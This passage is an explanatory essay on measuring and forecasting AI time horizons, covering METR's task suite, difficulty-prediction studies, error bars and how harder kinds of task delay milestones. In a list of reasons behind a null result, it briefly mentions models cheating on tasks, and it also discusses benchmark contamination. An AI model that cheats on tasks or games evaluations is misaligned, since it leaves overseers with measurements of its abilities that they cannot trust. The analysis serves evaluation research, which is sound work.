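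The supplement to the Nature paper reports what happened when Zhou and colleagues gave the program only some of the scores:

| Scores used | AUC on questions from familiar benchmarks | AUC on questions from new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.731 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.644 |

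To find the most important scores, the researchers shuffled one score at a time among the questions and measured how much worse the predictions became. The top six were knowing what one doesn't know, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, forming abstractions, logical reasoning and recognising relevant information.

Atypicality ranked eighth for OpenAI's and Meta's models and tenth for DeepSeek's. Volume ranked tenth for OpenAI's models, seventh for Meta's, and outside the top ten for DeepSeek's.

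This ranking is a poor guide to what causes failures, because shuffling understates the importance of scores that overlap. If atypical questions usually also need difficult logic, the program can still use the logic ratings when the atypicality ratings are shuffled. In the table, atypicality, volume and unguessability reach an AUC of 0.742 by themselves, but removing all three from the full set lowers AUC by only 0.011, so the other 16 scores must contain most of the same information.

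The correlations between the scales confirm this. Atypicality and volume both correlate strongly with other demands in this collection, and forming abstractions has two correlations above 0.8. So a low rank for atypicality is weak evidence that obscurity matters less than logic. The 0.742 also isn't strong evidence that obscurity matters a lot, because much of it may come from unguessability, the second most important score overall.

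The scales carry more information than a single rating. On familiar benchmarks, AUC was 0.838 with the 19 scores and 0.729 when GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. But Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the scales with measured human times, so we don't know how much they would improve on METR's approach. Part of the scales' advantage may also come from revealing which benchmark a question belongs to. For instance, a program could learn that questions with a lot of chemistry and no multiple choice come from a benchmark that the model usually fails. Such patterns would help less on new benchmarks, where AUC dropped.

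The importance of domain knowledge also varied between models. Knowledge of the natural sciences ranked fourth for DeepSeek's models but outside the top ten for OpenAI's and Meta's. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in how much they knew, and that training models to reason at length improved their logic, quantitative reasoning, abstraction and understanding of other minds.

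The rankings are hard to apply to current models because the newest models in the study date from around the start of 2025, and later ones have had much more training in reasoning. The predictions were already less reliable for the strongest model, o1. On new benchmarks, predictions from the six most important scores had an AUC of 0.737 for o1, compared with 0.814 for GPT-4o.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, presents the method as a way to explain differences in performance as well as predict them. The preprint goes further and calls the explanations causal. If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and the preprint attributes the failure to that gap. This is a reasonable guess, but to establish the cause, the study would have needed to show that the model succeeds when only that demand is lowered, and it didn't test this.

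### Predicting difficulty before running agents

ADeLe's questions need only a written answer. Tasks for agents take longer and cost more to run, so it is useful to predict their difficulty in advance. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

Researchers used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of tasks in four coding benchmarks from agents' past results. They then trained a formula to predict those difficulties from 15 ratings, 12 by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 by an agent running GPT-5.4 that explored the code. The ratings relate to all four factors and include specialised knowledge, atypicality, logical reasoning, the size of the codebase and how much of it the solver has to understand.

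On tasks not used to fit the formula, AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored between 0.66 and 0.73. The researchers also left out one whole benchmark at a time and tested the formula on it. AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, compared with a baseline of 0.571. On GSO, a test of making programs faster, AUC was 0.743, compared with a baseline of 0.637.

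The task description contains only part of the information about how hard a task is. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the description alone gave an AUC of 0.786, which rose to 0.845 when the raters could also use the code, the tests and the official solution. On GSO, adding only the official solution raised AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a new task would have no solution to show the rater, so their predictions would probably be worse.

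These results can't separate the factors, partly because the ratings combine them. The highest rating for specialised knowledge goes to tasks that need either obscure programming interfaces or deep expertise in a field. Ge and colleagues also predicted total difficulty, not the difficulty that remains after accounting for human completion time, so a rating for the complexity of the solution could predict failure only because complex solutions take longer to write.

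Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, object to judging such predictions by AUC because a program can score well just by identifying which agents are strong. Suppose a strong agent passes 90% of tasks, a weak one passes 10%, and a program gives every task the same difficulty. A randomly chosen success probably belongs to the strong agent and a randomly chosen failure to the weak one, so the program's AUC is 0.90 even though it doesn't distinguish between tasks.

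The same thing happens with real data. Krsteski and Meyer collected results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. Each agent was a different combination of model and software, and the tasks came from 17 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics, web browsing and office work. Giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, even though this treats all tasks in a benchmark as equally difficult. Using difficulties estimated from the agents' actual results produced only 0.937.

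An AUC of 0.84 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the gain over a suitable baseline is more informative. Ge and colleagues reported such a baseline, and their ratings improved on it by 0.06 to 0.12 for unseen tasks. Differences between benchmarks can inflate ADeLe's AUC, but differences between models can't, because ADeLe trains a separate program for each model.

Krsteski and Meyer instead used rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put tasks in exactly the right order of difficulty and 0 if they are unrelated to it. They also measured difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark, so knowing which benchmarks are hard no longer helped:

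| Information used | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Summary of the text's meaning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy measures how unsure a model is about what comes next in a text:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to v as the next token. H is 0 if the model is certain and about 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out some reasoning about each task, and then calculated how unsure a small open model was at each point in that reasoning. Rare material could raise entropy, but so could a problem with many plausible next steps, so entropy mixes obscurity with type of reasoning.

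The weak result for text length is little evidence against reading load as a source of difficulty. The text describes the task, its environment and the available actions, but an agent may also have to read many files that the text doesn't mention.

Even with every feature, the predictions are rough. In a run with different training splits, where the rank correlation was 0.454, the program picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time. On new benchmarks it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

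Krsteski and Meyer also had human times for 1,676 tasks, and the rank correlation between those times and the difficulty estimated from agents' results was 0.422. On METR's own tasks, BRIDGE found an R² of 0.81, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.9. Rank and ordinary correlations aren't identical measures, and the human times in a mixed collection are probably of uneven quality. Still, the gap fits the other evidence that human time predicts difficulty less well across many kinds of task than within METR's suite.

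Large prediction errors can also reveal faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The description of one faulty task, a bug fix in Django (a tool for building websites), left out information that the solver needed. Krsteski and Meyer's program predicted that this task would be of about average difficulty, but agents passed it only 9% of the time. The program predicted the same difficulty for another Django fix, but agents passed that one 72% of the time. OpenAI had listed the second fix as an example of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen the solution in training.

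An audit had already flagged both examples, so they can't show how reliably this method finds bad tasks. But they do show that a task with a missing instruction looks just like one with high residual difficulty. If such faults are more common in obscure tasks, obscurity will appear to matter more than it does.

### A null result on METR's tasks

A more direct test is whether the factors predict residual difficulty, the part that human completion time doesn't explain. In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's task data ran this test on METR's longer tasks and found that the factors predicted almost none of it.

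GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions about the task. The questions covered whether the task resembled what AI companies train on, whether it was purely software engineering, whether it needed a new idea, whether the agent could check its own work with little effort, and whether the work divided into short pieces. The researcher then averaged each task's residual difficulty over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

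The researcher named three factors as the most promising before running the full analysis. One combined two traits of a task, being easy to check and not needing a new idea, which is close to Greenblatt's description of the tasks that agents do best. All three factors had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected.

Only one of the other factors had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Models did slightly better than predicted on tasks that an agent could solve by repeatedly combining approaches it already knew. This result was borderline and appeared on only one of the researcher's three measures. The statistical correction accounted for the number of factors but apparently not for the number of measures, so the finding could easily be due to chance.

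The researcher still believes that models are much better at some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons why the analysis might have missed the pattern:

- METR's suite contains only software tasks that a program can score, so its tasks may be too similar.
- GPT-5.4's answers may be wrong, and a yes-or-no answer loses detail. It also didn't see the official solutions, which would have helped it judge how much new thinking a task needed.
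- The human times are imperfect, which makes the residuals noisy.
- Models that cheat on a task score zero, even if they could have solved it honestly.
- Several factors may matter at once and overlap in complicated ways.

The similarity of the tasks is a strong reason why even a very important factor might seem to have no effect. For example, if an agent can check its work on nearly every task in the suite, there are too few exceptions to show what happens when it can't.

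Noise is just as serious a problem. Suppose there are 150 tasks, half of them have a certain property, and residuals typically differ from their average by 30 percentage points. The estimated effect of the property would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. At a slope of 0.6, a 10-point drop from 50% is equivalent to making a task 1.6 times as long. An effect of that size would be worth knowing about, but the analysis would probably miss it.

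Factors also have little room to raise a strong model's success rate. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, a model should already pass 81% of one-hour tasks, so no factor could raise that by more than 19 points. The researcher repeated the analysis with a residual that allows for the smaller chance variation near 0% and 100%, and the results hardly changed. The choice of residual is therefore a less likely explanation, though changing it can't add information that near-perfect scores lack.

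The null result is better evidence against very large effects. At a slope of 0.6, the twentyfold longer horizon that Greenblatt estimated for easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas would raise success from 50% to 93%. A difference that large should have been visible if METR's suite contained many tasks of this kind and many of other kinds, and if GPT-5.4 could tell them apart. So either the suite has too few clear examples, GPT-5.4's ratings are poor, or the advantage within the suite is much smaller than Greenblatt estimated.

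The result also contrasts with METR's own study of messiness, in which a simple count of properties explained about a quarter of the variation in performance that task length did not explain. Adding up many properties averages out some of the errors in each. METR also had people rate the tasks, and chose properties it expected to trouble the models of the time. The later analysis tested factors one by one on stronger models. The studies are compatible if many properties each have a small effect, or if newer models have overcome some of the obstacles on METR's list.

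### Pairs of tasks that differ in one factor

Better ratings wouldn't fully solve the problem, because real tasks would still combine the factors in ways that researchers don't control. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only predictive, and suggest building tasks that differ in one respect. Researchers could write two versions of each task, run the same models on both and compare the success rates. The tests that disguised the languages in Linguistics Olympiad problems are among the closest existing examples.

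The result for each pair is the shift in log-odds:

Δ = ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))

where p₁ is the success rate on the original version and p₂ is the rate on the changed version. This is the full effect of the change. If people also do both versions under timed conditions, researchers can work out how much of the shift human time would have predicted and remove it:

R = Δ + β log₂(t₂/t₁)

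where t₁ and t₂ are the human completion times, β is the model's slope and R is the shift in residual difficulty. For the invented tasks with the familiar and rare libraries, Δ is −1.2. Human time doubles, which accounts for 0.6 of the drop, so R is −0.6. Reporting both numbers avoids having to choose between the two meanings of obscurity's effect.

Each factor needs its own kind of pair, and each has something that could go wrong:

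| Factor | What changes | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The solver fills in the same form as text or with a mouse and screen | The text may reveal labels that are hard to find on the screen |
| Obscurity | The program uses a well-known library or an equivalent one that few people use | The rare library may be badly designed or have a worse manual |
| Type of reasoning | The solver gets the key idea for a proof or has to find it | The hint may also show which facts are relevant |
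| Reading load | The same fault is in a small program or a large one | The large program may take longer to run and test |

A single pair gives a very imprecise estimate. Suppose a model's true success rates on the two versions are 70% and 50%, a shift of 0.85 in log-odds. With eight runs of each version, the typical error in the estimated shift is about 1.0, larger than the shift itself. With 50 such pairs, the error in the average shift falls to about 0.15, plus any uncertainty from real differences between pairs.

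The tasks also need to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, because a pair provides almost no information about the shift if the model passes every run of both versions or fails every run. All-or-nothing results are common in METR's data. Researchers could choose tasks close to each model's horizon. They could also estimate one average shift from all the pairs together, which avoids infinite log-odds for individual tasks.

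Pairs of tasks that differ in only one factor can't show whether one factor increases the effect of another. A rare programming language might matter little in a ten-line program but a great deal in a large one, where the model has to read thousands of unfamiliar lines. Testing this takes four versions of each task, one for each combination of common or rare language and small or large program. If the effects add up in log-odds, the rare language should shift the log-odds of success by the same amount in small and large programs. Testing every combination of all four factors would take 16 versions of each task, and timing people on each would be expensive. Each version would also need different people, because someone who has done one version already knows much of the answer to the others.

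The design works best for properties that someone can change without altering the rest of the task. Replacing a library is fairly easy, but no small edit turns routine research into research that needs a new idea. A hint that gives the idea away can do the reverse, but only for problems that someone has already solved. For open problems, researchers would still have to compare different tasks.

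## What the other factors do to time-horizon estimates and forecasts

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. If evaluators replace familiar tasks with obscure ones that take people just as long, the horizon usually falls even though the model hasn't changed. The growth rate can stay the same, however. For example, if obscure tasks are always as hard for models as familiar tasks that take people four times as long, models reach any given horizon later on the obscure tasks, but their horizons double just as often.

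### The same model on different tasks

Nguyen and Fithian define a model's time horizon relative to a larger population of tasks, from which they imagine drawing tasks at random. They average the model's success over all the tasks of a given length in that population, so a different population can give a different horizon.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours on tasks that use well-known software libraries and 1 hour on tasks that use rare ones, with a slope of 0.6 on both. For this model, a rare-library task is as hard as a familiar one that takes four times as long. Call this multiple k. The model's horizon on a mixed suite then depends on the share of rare-library tasks:

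| Share of rare-library tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 4 hours |
| One quarter | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| Half | 2 hours |
| Three quarters | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| All | 1 hour |

If k is 4, raising the share from one quarter to three quarters halves the horizon. A change in domain, type of reasoning or reading load would work the same way, and k can be much larger than 4.

The mix may also differ between short and long tasks, which would distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching its models to hack. If so,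 the low estimate partly reflected the tasks' domain, but six tasks are too few to settle the question.

### How wide the error bars are

METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a gap of 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa wrote that he couldn't say whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

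METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means it repeatedly draws random samples from its own task families, tasks and attempts and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The intervals therefore measure how much the estimate depends on which of these tasks happen to be in the suite. They don't measure how the horizon would differ for legal work or mouse-driven software, because the samples never include either. Comparisons between two models are a little more precise, since the same tasks tend to be hard for both.

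Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler accounted for random error in those times and found that the intervals widened by only 14%. But if the times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

METR's March note compares the main sources of uncertainty and concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistical model. These are METR's estimates of what each one does to the 50% horizon:

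| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

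A few tasks can change a time-horizon estimate considerably. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference comes from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine learning research problems. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks, and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three others.

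Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Claude Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Those are optimisation problems, which the model seems to do well on in general, so the longer horizon may reflect a real strength in one type of task. The 7-hour figure is still the better guide to other long tasks.

### Training for the topics in the suite

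In 2025, the best models had time horizons in the range where METR had only 14 tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that most of these tasks covered cybersecurity or machine learning. METR had published a description of each task in the larger collection they came from, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could buy or generate training problems on the same topics. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably raise the estimate. The post doesn't accuse companies of doing this on purpose. They want models that are good at these topics anyway, and OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex models at some of them.

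The post also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's method. In its analysis, much the same trend appears when horizons are estimated from each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7, without data on which tasks the model passed. A commenter noted that the underlying gains in accuracy were small. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly three times the horizon of o3, but scored 75% overall compared with o3's 66%.

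A METR employee replied that many other curves also produce an exponential trend, because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and models' overall scores rise at a fairly steady rate. This answers the complaint about the logistic curve, but it also confirms that horizon growth depends on how the suite's designers spread out the task lengths.

METR largely agrees with its critics about the small number of tasks. One of the original study's authors replied that he ranks the number and range of tasks among the top reasons why people overrate the horizon. The January note that followed says that the long-run growth rate, which is based on a very wide range of task lengths, matters more than any one model's horizon. METR also acknowledges a problem that more tasks won't solve. Companies can train on tasks that software can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks will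 probably overstate models' abilities unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training.

These replies support the trend since 2019 more strongly than they support the estimates for 2025. Targeted training would make models improve faster on the suite's topics than on other work, so the suite's recent growth rate would overstate progress on that other work. METR compared domains and found similar growth on benchmarks in several other fields, which is evidence against a large effect, although companies could train for most of those benchmarks too.

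Models may also have memorised the answers to some tasks. Witkin matched 35 of the original suite's task families to METR's ratings of contamination risk and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. When METR left out the public tasks in a March check, most models' 50% horizons barely changed. But the check covered tasks that METR itself had listed publicly, so it may have missed others whose solutions had appeared elsewhere.

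### The newest horizons and the new tasks

METR has changed its tasks twice in 2026. In January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR reports that the new estimates generally lay within the old intervals and attributes the changes mostly to the new tasks and random noise.

The second change came with the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which put the longest horizons at about a working week. Faisal reports that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the error bars on a one-week horizon matter at least as much as those on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon.

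Changing the tasks also makes it harder to judge whether a forecast was right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By early March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought this was much too conservative. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is at the edge of the predicted range. But part of the difference between 24 and 40 hours could come from the new tasks, and measuring how much would require running the same models on both suites.

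### How much a harder kind of task delays a milestone

Suppose models have a horizon of h on one kind of task, the horizon doubles every T months, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach a milestone H. The answer is T log₂(H/h) months. On another kind of task that behaves as if it were k times longer, the horizon today is only h/k, so the wait is

T log₂(kH/h) = T log₂(H/h) + T log₂ k

The second term is the delay. It contains neither H nor h, so every milestone arrives late by the same log₂ k doublings, and the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If obscurity makes tasks behave as if they were four times longer, the delay at that rate is two doublings, or 14 months. These are the delays in months for other values:

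| k | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 | 12 |
| 40 | 37 | 21 | 19 |
| 100 | 47 | 27 | 24 |

METR's 2025 comparison of published benchmark scores found that time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for other fields. If horizons double every four months, the formula gives a delay of 21 to 27 months, close to METR's own figure of about two years. Both figures come from the same trend lines, so their agreement confirms only that horizons for computer use and the other fields were growing at similar rates.

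A large gap in horizons can thus be a fairly short gap in time, and it gets shorter as progress speeds up. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year by January, or doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the rate reported in November was still tenfold a year.

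The delay can also explain why two forecasters disagree. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, after 2.1 doublings, around July 2027. They would reach it in early 2028 on tasks with a k of 4, and in early 2029 on tasks with a k of 40. Two forecasters who agree on how fast models improve would therefore give dates 19 months apart if one follows the new suite and the other cares about tasks 40 times harder.

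### When the gap shrinks or grows

The delay is the same for every milestone only if k stays constant. If k changes, the two kinds of task have different doubling times:

1/T′ = 1/T − g

where

- T is the doubling time on the original tasks, in months;
- T′ is the doubling time on the harder tasks;
- g is the number of times k doubles per month, which is negative if k is shrinking.

Take a milestone that is eight times the current horizon, so that models reach it on the original tasks after three doublings, or 12 months. On tasks with a k of 4 today, the wait depends heavily on what happens to k:

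| What happens to k | Doubling time on harder tasks | Months to the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 4 | 4 months | 20 | 8 months |
| It halves every year | 3 months | 15 | 3 months |
| It doubles every year | 6 months | 30 | 18 months |

The three cases differ even more for more distant milestones. In a long-range forecast, whether k is growing or shrinking can therefore matter more than its current size.

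Some evidence suggests that k is often fairly stable. Success rates on METR's messier and tidier tasks rose by the same amount, and computer use was roughly as far behind software in June 2026 as in 2025. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but it dealt with errors in human times, not differences between kinds of task.

The value of k for obscurity has sometimes fallen sharply. GPT-4's performance dropped as much on the rarer letter shift as it would have if the task had become over 300 times longer, but a year later o1-preview showed almost no gap on the same kind of puzzle. Judgment shows early signs of improvement. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Ratings like these can't be converted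 into a value of k because they aren't tied to human completion times.

In self-driving, k grows. With a doubling time of 20 months for Tesla's software and 4 months for other fields, the formula implies that k doubles every 5 months.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that k is growing for ordinary work inside AI companies. In data from OpenAI and Google on how their models handle real tasks, the horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also projected METR-style horizons from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and these were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If those ratios stayed constant, they would amount to a delay of about a year and a half at the November rate, but Faisal puts the increase in the gap at roughly threefold since June.

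The gap is credible, because OpenAI also says that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, but its size is less certain. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and at a slope of 0.6 this alone would make its 80% horizon five times shorter.

The widening of the gap is even more doubtful. Unless the companies' own horizons declined, the projected horizon would have to double about every three months for the gap to triple in five, which is faster than METR's measured rate. Some of the increase may therefore come from the projection. Measuring both kinds of task repeatedly, with the same models and scoring, would give much better evidence.

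Witkin has a different reason to think that the growth rate is too high. METR's baseliners often worked outside their speciality, and Witkin suspects that experts would be faster mainly on long tasks. If so, METR overstates the length of long tasks, and horizons are growing more slowly than it estimates. The little evidence available suggests the opposite, that true growth is faster. On METR's internal repository issues, unfamiliarity with the code seemed to add about 80 minutes to contractors' times, regardless of the length of the task. Subtracting 80 minutes turns a rise from 2 to 4 hours, which is one doubling, into a rise from 40 to 160 minutes, which is two. This evidence comes from only four issues, so neither view is secure.

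Even for the original tasks, the relationship between human completion time and difficulty for models may not hold as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the trend of shorter ones. If difficulty levelled off beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in a model would multiply its time horizon. If difficulty rose steeply, time horizons would seem to stall even while models kept getting better.

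Forecasts are very sensitive to how much harder each successive doubling of the time horizon is. The AI Futures Project includes a parameter for this in its forecast of when AI will automate AI research. According to METR's January note, varying that parameter within its plausible range moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Questions to ask about a reported horizon

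Nguyen and Fithian propose a checklist for judging whether horizons measure what people want them to. It asks, among other things, whether the tasks resemble real work, whether human time predicts which ones models fail, and whether equal multiples mean equal progress. A reader without access to the data can ask simpler questions:

- **What kinds of task does the suite contain?** METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a software horizon says little about accounting.
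- **How many tasks are close to the horizon, and on what topics?** Six contest problems are enough to move an estimate.
- **Whose time is it?** A company's own experienced staff would usually be faster than METR's baseliners.
- **Did anyone time people on the long tasks?** If experts guessed the times, the horizon inherits their errors.
- **What success rate does it use?** METR notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.
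- **Did the tasks change since the earlier estimate?** A longer horizon on a new suite may come from the tasks, the model or both.
- **Is it a measurement or a projection?** Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps use projected horizons, which add the error of the conversion to the error of the original estimates.
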